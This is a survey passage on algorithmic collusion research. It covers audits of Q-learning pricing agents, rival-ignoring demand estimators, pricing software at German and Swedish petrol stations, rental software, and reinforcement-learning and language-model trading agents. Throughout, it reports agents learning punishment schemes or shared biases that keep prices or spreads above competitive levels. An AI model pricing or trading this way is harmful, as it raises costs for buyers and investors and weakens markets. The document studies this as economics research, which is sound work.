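Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, rejects the defence and argues that even the original result was spurious. Each seller first estimates how profitable its prices are while its rival is still experimenting, and these estimates persist after both have stopped experimenting. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that the best available price in the original market against a rival that picks at random is 1.58, well above the competitive price. Lambin reports that sellers without memory also reach supra-competitive prices in that market. Calvano and colleagues had found only a small effect for such sellers, little more than the price grid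 would produce. A small effect would still count as supra-competitive, so Lambin's argument depends heavily on the size of the effect he found.

Abada and Lambin named insufficient exploration as one source of what they call "seemingly collusive" outcomes. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov later reported simulations in which more sophisticated algorithms exploited seemingly collusive ones. They suggest that advances in pricing software might therefore reduce the problem in some situations.

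### Price wars after a price rise

*On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) found that price rises set off price wars, as undercuts do. One might not expect this if the low prices after an undercut are a punishment, since a seller would then have reason to welcome a rival's price rise. The algorithms could also settle on outcomes worse than the competitive one and penalise departures from those outcomes.

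Calvano and colleagues replied that this is genuine collusion, because Friedman's trigger strategy also punishes a firm for either raising or cutting its price from the collusive level. Epivent and Lambin agree that such behaviour can be part of an equilibrium. But a human cartel would hardly start a price war because one member had raised its price. Calvano and colleagues admit they find it puzzling that a program would learn to do this by trial and error.

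### An audit of 1,024 trained pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested these objections together. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market for two million rounds each, then switched off learning and experimentation. The average collusion index was 0.67.

They first repeated the forced undercut. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, by 0.30 on average, and 98 per cent of pairs later returned to their previous prices. Den Boer and colleagues had objected that Calvano and colleagues' averages might hide many pairs that behaved differently, but few pairs did so in this population.

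The audit then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival responded by cutting its own price to about 1.51 on average, and prices then recovered as they had after an undercut. This confirms Epivent and Lambin's finding on a large scale.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attach most importance to their explanation of why prices recover. Once learning has stopped, last round's two prices determine the next two, so every starting situation eventually leads to a steady pair of prices or a repeating cycle. For 914 pairs of algorithms, all 225 starting situations led to the same steady prices or cycle, so prices would have returned there after any disturbance. Training affected the recovery, since pairs with randomly filled tables returned in only 70 per cent of trials and took about 14 rounds instead of 5.

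This finding alone does not rule out a punishment scheme, because two sellers that both play win-stay, lose-shift also return to the high price from every possible situation, and their punishments make undercutting unprofitable.

The audit's evidence about incentives counts more strongly against reading the prices as genuine collusion. In 92 per cent of pairs, a one-round undercut followed by a return to the old policy was unprofitable. On average, the undercutter gained 0.035 at first and later lost 0.208 in discounted profit, much as Calvano and colleagues had found. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated each seller's best possible policy against its partner's frozen table. This policy took the partner's reactions into account and could depart from the usual prices for as long as that was profitable. It raised discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. Only 124 of the 2,048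 sellers were already playing a best response, and both sellers were doing so in only one pair.

An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose two sellers normally charge 1.78 and earn 0.32 each. If one cuts its price, the rival retaliates, and the first seller follows its own table back to 1.78, so the cut is unprofitable. But the rival's table might also have it keep charging 1.89 in a situation where the other seller charges 1.66. A seller that used the price war to reach that situation could stay there and earn about 0.40 every round. A test that changes the seller's price for only one round would miss this opportunity because the seller then goes straight back to its old policy.

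Calvano and colleagues had reported that both sellers were playing a best response on path in about half of their sessions, which is hard to reconcile with one pair in 1,024. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso explain the difference by reading the earlier check as a test of single price changes, after which the seller follows its own learned policy. That reading may be wrong, because Calvano and colleagues calculated the true value of each entry against the rival's fixed policy, and such values normally assume the best possible play afterwards. If theirs did, the two findings conflict.

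The audit also stopped training every pair after two million rounds and returned the sellers to random situations every 10,000 rounds, whereas Calvano and colleagues trained each pair until its policies were stable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs by the original rule, and the best policy still gained 10.4 per cent on average. Five pairs are too few to show how common best responses are among fully trained sellers.

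Two further tests checked for a punishment rule in the sellers' tables. The audit matched each seller with a program that followed Friedman's trigger and began by cooperating. Within four rounds, 77 per cent of the sellers had undercut the program, and they never restored cooperation. Because the sellers were frozen and could not learn how a new opponent behaved, this shows only that their existing tables were unsuited to cooperating with the program. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also wrote punishment rules by hand into tables of the same size, and the rules worked as intended, so the sellers' tables could have held a clear punishment rule if the sellers had learned one.

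The audit also varied the number of available prices while keeping training at two million rounds. The average collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that prices were still above the competitive level with 200 prices. This may not be due to coordination, because an index of about 0.23 means a price of about 1.58, roughly the best price against a random rival. Calvano and colleagues initially fill their tables with the profits a seller would earn against such a rival. If the audit did the same, its sellers may have kept many of their initial values, since a table for 200 prices has eight million entries, four for every round of training.

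All these results come from one market and from tabular Q-learners. Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* gives some reason to think that newer methods make smaller mistakes. Its soft actor-critic agents use one neural network to estimate values and another to choose prices from a continuous range. After about 50,000 rounds, learned punishments made one-round deviations unprofitable in 36 per cent of the cases tested. Where punishments did not support the high prices, deviations typically gained only hundredths of a per cent. Frick concludes that the successful sellers were playing best responses to each other, but the audit shows why testing one-round deviations may not be enough to establish this.

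### Changing partners

A seller that has learned a general way of colluding should be able to use it with another seller trained in the same way. Calvano and colleagues tested this in their original study by matching sellers from different sessions and letting them keep learning. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent. Further learning partly restored it, but took tens of thousands of rounds. For sellers that reprice every hour, even 10,000 rounds would take more than a year, during which they would earn the lower profits.

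Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn repeated the exercise with learning switched off and 20 available prices. On average, the re-paired sellers went back to competitive pricing. The researchers attributed this to overfitting, meaning that each policy suited the opponent it had trained against but few others.

The audit provides the largest test of this kind. Across 2,000 random pairings of frozen sellers from different training runs, the average collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and 7.4 per cent of the pairings priced below the competitive level. Being used to different prices explains little of the drop, because the index was still only 0.138 when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched sellers whose original pairs had settled on the same price. These sellers agreed on the usual price but not on what to do in other situations, so they could not return to it.

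The result may depend on what sellers remember. Eschenbaum and co-authors also trained sellers that remembered only their own last price, and their collusion survived in new settings. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) describes how sellers can sustain high prices without responding to their rivals at all. They learn to punish themselves for cutting their price by charging low prices afterwards. Such a policy depends less on a particular partner's reactions, which may explain why it transfers better.

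### Sellers that ignore their rivals

Many firms use simpler software than any of these learners. It fits a demand curve to the firm's own past prices and sales, picks the price that looks best on that curve, and repeats this as new sales come in. If the software leaves out competitors' prices, it cannot punish a competitor for undercutting, yet prices can still rise.

The cause is a statistical error. Suppose a seller's true sales are

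q = a − b · (own price) + c · (rival's price)

and the rival's price has tended to rise by r whenever the seller's own price rose by 1. A line fitted only to the seller's own prices will have a slope of −(b − c·r) instead of −b. If r is positive, the seller underestimates how many buyers a price rise would cost it, because its rival was usually raising prices at the same time. When two identical sellers with no production costs make this error and r stays constant, their prices settle at

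p = a / (2b − c − c·r).

With a = 2.5, b = 1 and c = 0.4, the price rises from the competitive price of 1.56 when r is 0 to 1.79 when r is 0.5. It reaches the monopoly price of 2.08 when r is 1, meaning the two prices move one for one.

Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, show how the correlation can arise without any coordination. Their sellers first try random prices independently, then always charge the price that looks best. Prices end above the competitive level if the sellers' average trial prices are similar and on the same side of that level. The sellers then tend to adjust their prices in the same direction, which produces the correlation that misleads them.

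Baek and colleagues obtain an exact result for sellers that have the same average trial price, vary their trial prices very little, and continue for long enough. Trials between the competitive and monopoly prices leave prices where they started, while trials below the competitive price or above the monopoly price lead to the monopoly price. In the example above, two sellers that both began with prices around 1.20 would end up at 2.08. Simulations based on the Greater Boston rental market also produced prices above the competitive level, under less restrictive assumptions and over realistic periods.

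*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies sellers that make the same error but keep adding independent random changes to their prices. Prices converge to the competitive level if these changes remain large enough, but if the changes shrink too quickly, prices can settle at many different levels, some nearly competitive and others close to the monopoly price. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms* (Hansen, Misra and Pai), found that noise in sales data also affects prices. In the market it studied, prices stayed competitive when sellers could learn little about demand from price experiments, and rose when the experiments were very informative.

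Firms may not have a reason to keep using software that ignores rivals' prices. In Wu and Zeevi's model, a seller that takes those prices into account earns more than one that ignores them, and its presence makes the market competitive. If every seller chooses its method with this in mind, all of them will track their rivals' prices. But collecting those prices can be expensive or impossible, so some firms may go on ignoring them.

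These sellers can charge prices as high as a cartel's, which is full collusion if judged by outcome. But their mechanism is not collusive because the high prices don't depend on retaliation, so a firm could remove all retaliation from its pricing software and still charge the monopoly price. The sellers also fail to optimize, since each could earn more with a correct demand model.

### Common ground

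Both sides agree that Q-learners reliably reach high prices in Calvano and colleagues' market, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not dispute the harm to buyers. But the result is robust only for a given way of learning.

The two sides also agree that sellers that condition on each other's prices learn coordination that is specific to the pair, or "almost completely pair-specific", as Calvano and colleagues put it. A collusion index measured in such a market therefore cannot be attributed to one seller alone.

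## Margins at German petrol stations after pricing software arrived

Economists often don't know which firms in real markets let software set their prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) nevertheless produced the first empirical study of how such software affects competition, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. It covers petrol stations in Germany, where the software became widely available in 2017.

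German stations must report every price change in real time to a public office, the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, which passes the prices on to websites, phone apps and satellite navigation systems. The authorities introduced this rule in August 2013 because they were worried about high prices and tacit collusion. The rule gave Assad and colleagues the prices of every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018. It also gives pricing software nearly all competitors' prices, so a station that undercuts its neighbour can expect a quick response.

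One such program was Pricecast Fuel, from the Danish company a2i Systems. In a July 2020 draft, Assad and colleagues describe how it learns from a station's past sales, competitors' prices and conditions such as the weather. It then chooses prices meant to maximise the station's profit and learns from the resulting sales. Owners can also give it other goals, such as keeping their market share, or set a minimum price as a hard constraint. An outsider therefore can't be sure what reward any one station's software was maximising.

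### Working out which stations had adopted

Assad and colleagues had no record of when each station adopted the software, so they inferred it from changes in how the station priced. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarise the final version of the method, which used four markers:

- how many times a day the station changed its price;
- how quickly it responded to a competitor's price change;
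- how it responded to changes in the price of crude oil;
- how it responded to changes in the local weather.

For each station and marker, the researchers looked for a structural break, a lasting change in behaviour. They tested every week in a long window, measuring how much better the data fitted if behaviour could differ before and after that week. The week with the best fit became the candidate date for the break. For example, a station that changed its price four times a day until June 2017 and nine times a day afterwards would have a candidate break in June 2017.

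Every record has a best-fitting week for a break, even if nothing happened, so a single candidate is weak evidence of adoption. Assad and colleagues therefore counted a station as an adopter only if the candidates for at least two markers fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, but if the best weeks for four markers fell at random over three years, roughly a quarter would meet it by chance. The dates of the breaks are better evidence, because most came in the summer of 2017, when vendors' promotional material suggests the software was becoming widely available in Germany. Accidental matches would be spread over the whole period.

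A manager without software might also start repricing faster because a neighbour's software keeps changing prices, and the test could then count both stations as adopters. Assad and colleagues doubted in their July 2020 draft that this was a serious problem, because in many two-station markets the test found only one adopter.

### Using the brand's decision as an instrument

A simple before-and-after comparison is misleading because stations choose whether to adopt the software. Suppose a manager buys it because a low-priced competitor is about to open across the road. The station's margin (what it keeps per litre after taxes and the cost of the fuel) will probably fall, and the software will seem to be the cause.

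To separate the software's effect from other influences on margins, economists use an instrument, which is something that makes adoption more likely but has no other connection to the station's margin. Assad and colleagues chose the brand headquarters' decision to support the software. Headquarters can subsidise the software or train staff, which makes the brand's stations more likely to adopt for reasons unrelated to local competitors. They then estimated the effect only from differences in adoption that they could trace to the brand. They could directly observe neither headquarters' decisions nor adoption by individual stations, so they used the share of the brand's stations that the break test had counted as adopters as a proxy for headquarters' support.

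This instrument fails if headquarters changed its general pricing strategy when it introduced the software, because the estimate would then include the effects of both changes. In a January 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using local broadband quality as the instrument, since most of this software needs a constant internet connection. The estimates were similar, though somewhat larger. A brand's change of strategy wouldn't explain that result unless the change happened to vary with local broadband quality.

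Errors in the break test could still exaggerate the size of the effect. If a brand's support raised actual adoption by 50 percentage points but the test detected a rise of only 40, the calculation would divide the increase in margins by 0.4 instead of 0.5, making the estimated effect a quarter too large.

### Margins with and without an adopting rival

Assad and colleagues found that adopting pricing software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent on average. In the small markets, margins were almost 40 per cent higher where all stations adopted than where none did.

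The January 2021 draft reports that when both stations in a two-station market adopted the software, the average margin rose by 3.2 cents per litre and the average price by 4 cents, or 2 euros on a 50-litre tank. When only one adopted, neither the average margin nor the average price changed. Stations with no competitor in their postcode area had no statistically significant change in average margins or prices, and their highest prices fell.

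These results bear on whether tacit collusion arises from how agents interact. Software of the same general kind had no measurable effect on average margins when a manager set the rival's prices, but a large effect when the rival had also adopted it. A regulator that tested the software at only one of the competing stations would have found no measurable rise in average margins to penalise.

The percentages changed as the researchers revised the paper:

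| Version | Increase in margins from adoption | Increase where all stations in a small market adopted |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 12% | nearly 30% |
| September 2020 | 9% | 28% |
| January 2021 | 9% | 38% |
| Final version | about 15% | almost 40% |

The figures of 9 and 28 per cent come from Assad and colleagues' September 2020 draft and also appear in the working paper. Part of the later increase in the percentage effect seems to come from a lower baseline. In two-station markets where both stations adopted the software, margins rose by 3.4 cents in the July 2020 draft and 3.2 cents in the January 2021 draft, so the effect fell slightly in cents but grew as a percentage. These figures imply average margins without adoption of about 11 cents in the July draft and 8 cents in the January draft. The July draft measured margins above the price of crude oil, and a different measure of cost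 in the January draft would explain the gap.

The final version also replaced one of the original three markers and added another, counted 20 per cent of stations as adopters instead of 30, and included three-station markets. The basic pattern stayed the same across versions, but with so many changes it is hard to say which of them raised the station-level estimate from 9 to 15 per cent.

A 40 per cent increase in margins is large. In the simulated two-seller market, a margin 40 per cent above the competitive one would mean a price of 1.66 and a collusion index of 0.42. But German stations may already have been charging more than the competitive price before 2017, so the study's results aren't enough to calculate their collusion index.

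### The year before margins rose

In two-station markets where both stations adopted pricing software, margins began to rise only about a year later. Assad and colleagues take this delay as a sign that the software was learning to collude tacitly. They argue in their July 2020 draft that if the software had been unable to learn to compete, margins would have risen immediately.

A gradual rise is weaker evidence than this suggests, because Baek and colleagues' sellers, which ignore their rivals, can also drift towards high prices over time. The delay also doesn't closely match the Q-learning simulations. A station that repriced ten times a day would complete 3,650 rounds in a year, whereas Calvano and colleagues' sellers needed hundreds of thousands or more. Commercial software starts with historical data and may learn much faster, but owners could also have changed its settings during that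 year. Since the data end in December 2018, a station that adopted the software in mid-2017 had only about six months after that first year to show higher margins.

After two rival stations had both adopted pricing software, each became more likely to answer the other's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but their responses to price rises did not change in the same way. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Assad and colleagues suggest that the software had learned that undercutting would be unprofitable because the rival would always follow.

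Some of this may come from how adopters were identified. Speed of response was one of the markers, so stations that had begun to respond faster were more likely to count as adopters. That would not explain why these stations responded faster only to price cuts. But this behaviour doesn't have to be learned. A programmer can write a matching rule in one line, and Shell had started a price-matching policy in 2015, before the software became widespread. Clark and Ershov cautiously call the responses "somewhat analogous" to trigger or price-matching strategies.

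### Explanations that remain

Software can raise a station's margin without weakening competition, for example by following wholesale costs more closely or predicting busy hours. Those benefits should also appear at stations without competitors and at stations that adopt alone. The study found no such increase, which makes better forecasting an unlikely explanation for the 40 per cent. (A station alone in its postcode area may still compete with one just across the boundary, so the stations without competitors are an imperfect comparison.)

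The one-adopter result also counts against the explanation that the software raised margins without collusion, just by reacting to rivals' prices. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that simple algorithms that react this way can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium. Suppose that in the two-seller market from the simulations, seller 1 sets its price once a week, and seller 2's software replies within minutes with whatever price then earns it the most. Seller 1 has less to gain from a price cut, because seller 2 will lower its own price almost immediately. Seller 1's best price is therefore about 1.64, to which seller 2 replies with 1.55. Both prices are above the competitive price of 1.473. Seller 1 earns 0.237 and seller 2 earns 0.295, compared with a competitive profit of 0.223.

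In this explanation, neither seller punishes the other, and only one needs fast software. If it were the main cause of the German increase, margins should have risen in markets with one adopter, but they didn't. This evidence isn't conclusive, because managers without software may already have been repricing quickly enough to weaken the effect.

Several explanations fit a rise in margins that occurs only when all stations adopt the software. The programs may have learned a reward-punishment scheme, or they may have misestimated demand in related ways. Owners could also have set high minimum prices in the programs.

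Another possibility is that competing stations bought from the same vendor, and that its software used data from one to set prices for the other. Competition lawyers call coordination through a common supplier "hub-and-spoke" collusion, and it doesn't require two independent agents to learn anything about each other. a2i Systems offered its software to several brands in Germany, and the British company Kalibrate sold a similar product, but Assad and colleagues could not observe which one a station used. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of petrol-pricing software, partly to find out whether the effect comes from stations using the same algorithm or different ones.

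The researchers state in every version of the paper from July 2020 that, to their knowledge, "there is no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior" by any software firm or petrol brand they mention. They found higher margins where both rivals had apparently adopted pricing software, but their results can't show which of these mechanisms was responsible.

### Swedish stations with known adoption dates

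In *Algoritmisk prissättning på drivmedelsmarknader*, a report for the Swedish Competition Authority, Friberg (2024) calls the German study a very notable exception in a limited empirical literature. Later research with German station-level prices has addressed other questions. For example, *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit* (2026) concerns a rule that lets stations raise prices only once a day.

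Unlike Assad and colleagues, Friberg knew the exact date on which each station switched to AI pricing, because the four large Swedish chains had to tell the authority what software they used. His data cover January 2021 to August 2023, and the first stations switched in 2022. After switching, stations changed their prices much more often and by smaller amounts, which supports the use of frequent price changes as a marker of adoption in Germany.

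Their margins, however, were somewhat lower than those of comparable stations. In a later version of the study, *Pricing Algorithms*, Friberg (2025) adds that they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak in demand. The lower margins are consistent with the German results, because only a few stations in one chain had adopted the software. Most of them presumably competed with stations that had not, and in Germany margins didn't rise in that situation either. The Swedish stations had also used the software for less than two years.

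Three of the four chains also used simpler software that follows rules written by a programmer. Friberg compared stations with only one competitor within ten minutes' drive and found that those with rule-based software responded faster to price cuts than those where people set the prices. Prices differed little between pairs that used the same vendor and pairs that used different ones. This is some evidence against a shared vendor as the cause of high prices, but the German stations used a different kind of software.

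### Amazon, online pharmacies and rents

Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices of over-the-counter drugs from five large online retailers. Two could change prices within an hour, one daily and two only weekly. The researchers fitted their model of fast and slow sellers to these data and estimated that pricing algorithms raised average prices by about 5 per cent compared with a market where all sellers set prices simultaneously. The estimate depends on the model because they could not observe the same retailers without the algorithms.

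*Algorithmic Pricing Facilitates Tacit Collusion* (Musolff, 2022) compares Amazon sellers' prices just before and after they automated their pricing. Prices fell at first, but some sellers used rules that periodically raised their prices again, which led competitors to raise theirs. For instance, a program that always charges a cent less than the cheapest rival will follow that rival's price up as well as down. One seller can start the increase with a rule that anyone could read in its software, although the rule works only if competitors raise their prices in response.

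Calder-Wang and Kim (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, identified some of the software's users in the American rental market directly. They collected property managers' adoption decisions by hand and combined them with apartment rents from 2005 to 2019. Managers who used the software raised rents more in booms and lowered them more in busts, as better forecasting would produce. The researchers then tested whether rents better fitted a model in which each landlord maximised its own profit or one in which users of the same software coordinated. The coordination model fitted better, and they estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the average rent of the apartments concerned. Their result concerns landlords who share a vendor, the arrangement at issue in the lawsuits against the software company RealPage, so it offers little evidence about separately developed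 agents that learn to collude.

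## Trading agents that learn to hold back competition

Petrol stations weaken competition by posting higher prices, but traders in a financial market can do it in two other ways. Dealers can keep a wide spread, which is the gap between the price at which they will buy a security and the higher price at which they will sell it. Traders who know something about a security's value can buy or sell less of it than they would under competition, so that its price reflects less of what they know.

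### Two traders with the same information

Wide spreads work much like high prices in a shop, but trading less is harder to picture. Suppose the market expects an option contract to pay 100 when it expires tomorrow, and two trading firms have each worked out that it will pay 112. Every contract they buy pushes the price up by 0.01. If the firms buy x₁ and x₂ contracts, firm 1 earns

(12 − 0.01 · (x₁ + x₂)) · x₁

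and its most profitable order is 600 − x₂/2.

| Firm 1 buys | Firm 2 buys | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 108.00 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 300 | 300 | 106.00 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 450 | 300 | 107.50 | 2,025 | 1,350 |

At 400 contracts each, neither firm gains by changing its own order, so this is the competitive outcome. Orders of 300 each maximise the firms' joint profit, but a firm that expects its rival to buy 300 does best by buying 450. If the rival would respond by permanently returning to 400, holding back is more profitable once the discount factor reaches (2,025 − 1,800)/(2,025 − 1,600), or about 0.53.

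However, the firms see the price but not each other's orders. The price also moves with the orders of noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the contract's value, such as a need for cash. A firm that buys 450 contracts instead of 300 raises the price by 1.50, and so does a noise trader who buys 150.

### Q-learners as speculators

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) let Q-learners trade in a market of this kind. As of July 2025, the *American Economic Review* had asked them to revise and resubmit it.

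Their market extends a standard model by the economist Albert Kyle. A new short-lived asset trades in every round, and at the end of the round it pays its true value, which varies around an average of 1. In the basic version, two speculators know this value exactly when they place their orders. Three other groups take part:

- noise traders, whose orders are random;
- information-insensitive investors, such as pension funds hedging a risk, who buy more when the price is below its long-run average and sell when it is above;
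- a market maker, who sees only the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders and sets the price, weighing the cost of holding inventory against the error in the price.

The number of information-insensitive investors strongly affects how prices are set and how speculators trade. When there are many, they absorb the speculators' orders, and the price is roughly the one that balances the two sides. When there are few, the market maker focuses on inferring the true value from the orders it receives. Speculators then have to trade cautiously even under competition, because their orders reveal what they know.

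Each speculator's reward is its own trading profit. Its table covers 3,100 situations, each defined by last round's price, last round's true value and the current true value, with 15 possible orders in each. The speculator can therefore respond to how far last round's price moved towards the true value, and a large move suggests that somebody traded aggressively. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment, running each one until no policy had changed for a million rounds. This took between about 20 million and 50 billion rounds, depending on the experiment.

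### Punishment triggered by the price

With many information-insensitive investors and very little noise, the speculators' average profit gain was about 0.75. They sustained it with a price-trigger strategy, as in a 1984 model by Green and Porter. Traders place small orders as long as the price stays near the level small orders would produce. If the price moves too far from that level, which suggests that someone has departed from the scheme, they trade competitively for a while.

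Dou and colleagues tested for this by adding an unexpected noise order that moved the price against the speculators. An order of 0.25 per cent of a speculator's usual size had no effect on what the speculators did next. Orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all led them to trade more aggressively in the next round, by similar amounts. A price trigger would produce this kind of threshold, whereas a simple reaction to prices would grow with the size of the shock. The punishment continued more weakly for a second round, even though neither speculator had caused the price move.

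Dou and colleagues also forced one speculator to trade more aggressively for a single round. It gained in that round at its rival's expense, but in the next round both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When last round's price was removed from what the speculators could observe, the profit gain fell to zero. This is the strongest evidence that the speculators' responses to the price kept profits high, since it removes the monitoring without changing the rest of the market.

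The learned policies do not form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Numerical tests found no local deviation that a speculator would prefer, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's audit of pricing agents suggests that a longer, better-planned deviation might still be profitable.

Dou and colleagues explain how the Q-learners could arrive at such a scheme without reasoning about rivals. Early in training, orders are mostly random, and large orders earn the most against random opponents, so both speculators place large orders as experimenting declines. The price then moves most of the way to the true value, and the estimated value of large orders falls. Through occasional experiments, the speculators learn that small orders do better after rounds in which the price moved only moderately. Once both place small orders after such rounds, the price keeps moving moderately, and the pattern sustains itself.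 After a large price move, large orders are still the better choice, so both return to them.

### A shared bias against large orders

With 1,000 times as much noise, the speculators still earned profits well above the competitive level, but the trigger behavior disappeared. They did not respond to a noise shock, and when one was forced to trade aggressively, the other kept trading as before, even though it had lost money.

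Dou and colleagues attribute these profits to over-pruning, a learning bias that makes the programs discard aggressive orders after bad luck. In the example with two firms, noise traders who buy 500 contracts raise the price by 5. That costs a firm with an order for 450 contracts 2,250, but costs a firm with an order for 300 only 1,500. If noise traders sell 500 contracts instead, the firms gain the same amounts. Good and bad luck are equally likely, but they affect a Q-learner differently. After a few large losses, it lowers its estimate of what the order for 450 is worth and rarely tries it again, so the estimate stays low. After a few large gains, it repeats the order until its luck averages out and the estimate comes down. Luck changes the profit on large orders more, so they are more likely to end up undervalued. When both firms' programs make this mistake, each firm profits from the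 other's smaller orders.

More noise therefore weakens the price trigger, because it makes the price less useful for monitoring, but it strengthens the bias. As noise increased from very low to very high levels, the average profit gain first fell and then rose. Patience also affects the two mechanisms differently. A higher discount factor raised the profit gain when noise was low, as the theory of repeated games predicts, but made little difference when noise was high. With few information-insensitive investors, only the bias appeared, whatever the level of noise.

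An analysis published by the European Central Bank describes a similar bias in simulated fund investors. These Q-learners withdrew their money too often because each default they experienced lowered the value they assigned to staying invested. They gained nothing from sharing the bias, which suggests that speculators profit from it only because of how their market works.

### Profits, liquidity and the accuracy of prices

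Dou and colleagues report that a profit gain of 0.75 raised the speculators' profits by only about 10 per cent. The increase was small because there was little to gain from coordinating. In the worked example, even perfect coordination raises profits from 1,600 to 1,800, or 12.5 per cent, whereas the two sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market could raise theirs by about 50 per cent. The potential gain grows with the number of traders, reaching 56 per cent with four, but larger groups generally achieved a smaller share of it in the simulations.

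Under both mechanisms, more collusion meant less liquidity, less informative prices and more mispricing. When noise is low, a profit gain of 0.75 in the example corresponds to orders of 350 contracts and a price of 107.

| | Competition | Profit gain of 0.75 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit per firm | 1,600 | 1,750 | +9% |
| Gap between price and true value | 4 | 5 | +25% |
| Variance of informed orders relative to noise | 1 | 0.77 | −23% |

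The last row is the measure of price informativeness that Dou and colleagues use, scaled so that competition equals 1. They measure liquidity by how little of an additional noise order the market maker must absorb. In their market with many information-insensitive investors, the same restraint would reduce liquidity by about 30 per cent. The absolute effect is small, because the market maker there absorbs less than a millionth of any order.

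### Testing traders for punishment

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested Q-learning traders in a market without information-insensitive investors. They copied a running market, forced one trader to deviate in the copy, and kept all the random draws the same, so that any later difference between the two markets came from the deviation. The Q-learners' orders were 86 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. Yet the trader that deviated gained 23 per cent of a round's competitive profit, and its rival did not respond at all. Traders that gave no weight to the future, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, held back even more.

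With much less noise, the rival did respond, but too weakly to make deviating unprofitable. This supports Dou and colleagues' account of over-pruning. It is not evidence against the price trigger, because their theory rules out that trigger in markets without information-insensitive investors. Tran and Yu report that the bias disappears when the traders also update the values of orders they did not place. The same change had also removed some of the high prices among sellers.

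One of the small language models trained by reinforcement learning, Qwen3-0.6B, learned to order exactly as many units as the value stated in its instructions. In a market with a lot of noise trading, two copies of it earned about 15 per cent more than competitive traders, at least as much as a cartel would. But the model traded the same way when it was alone in the market. In a market with half as much noise, competitive traders would place smaller orders, so the same rule would be much more aggressive than competitive trading. A regulator looking only at profits could mistake this habit for a cartel in the first market and for fierce competition in the second.

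A much larger model, GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on, received only written instructions and traded at almost exactly the competitive level.

Goldstein (2026) argues in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that analysing each algorithm in isolation is not enough, because its environment consists of other algorithms. That is right for the price trigger, which needs a second trader to respond. Testing Qwen3-0.6B by itself would have revealed its rule, but not that the rule was profitable for a pair.

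### Dealers and large orders

*Dynamics of Market Making Algorithms in Dealer Markets* (Cont and Xiong, 2024) studies dealer programs that learn their quotes by deep reinforcement learning without sharing any information. The resulting spreads can be wider than the competitive ones.

Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, used Q-learning dealers whose clients might know more about the asset than the dealers did. The dealers learned to protect themselves against such clients, but they also charged a mark-up over the competitive price. This mark-up shrank as the number of dealers grew. Dou and colleagues point out that these dealers are stateless, meaning they do not base their quotes on past prices. They therefore cannot punish a rival for quoting a narrower spread, so the mark-up must have another cause.

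In *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, Cartea, Chang and Penalva (2022) studied the tick size, the smallest step by which a quote can change. They found that a large tick obstructs competition between learning dealers, while a smaller one lowers trading costs but slows learning. If the tick is 25 cents, for example, a dealer who wants to undercut a 50-cent spread has to give up half of it.

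Other agents carry out large orders for investors. Selling a million shares at once would depress the price, so an execution agent spreads the sale over time. When two agents are selling the same stock, each has a reason to sell before the other's sales lower the price, and this race makes both worse off. In a simulation by Lillo and Macrì (2024), two agents using deep reinforcement learning mostly avoided the race and came close to the best joint outcome.

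*Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) attributes high profits in this setting to the agents' memory. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) examines both collusive behaviour in such games and the games' outcomes. In *The Invisible Handshake* (2025), prices stay too high in a market where a market maker and a trader each adapt to increase their own wealth.

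In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a follow-up by Dou and colleagues that Goldstein summarised at the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, the speculators can plan over several rounds. They learn to buy together until they have created a bubble, and then to coordinate their selling. The market also has investors who buy when prices rise and arbitrageurs with too little capital to correct the price. Both conditions make a bubble easier to create, so the result may not apply to markets where arbitrageurs have plenty of capital.

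### The missing odd eighths on NASDAQ

Human dealers kept spreads wide on NASDAQ, an American stock market, in the early 1990s. They quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, so the narrowest possible spread was normally 12.5 cents. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) found almost no quotes ending in 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 7/8 for 70 of 100 actively traded stocks. If every dealer uses only even eighths, the spread can't be narrower than 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes would lose at least $250 to the spread, instead of $125.

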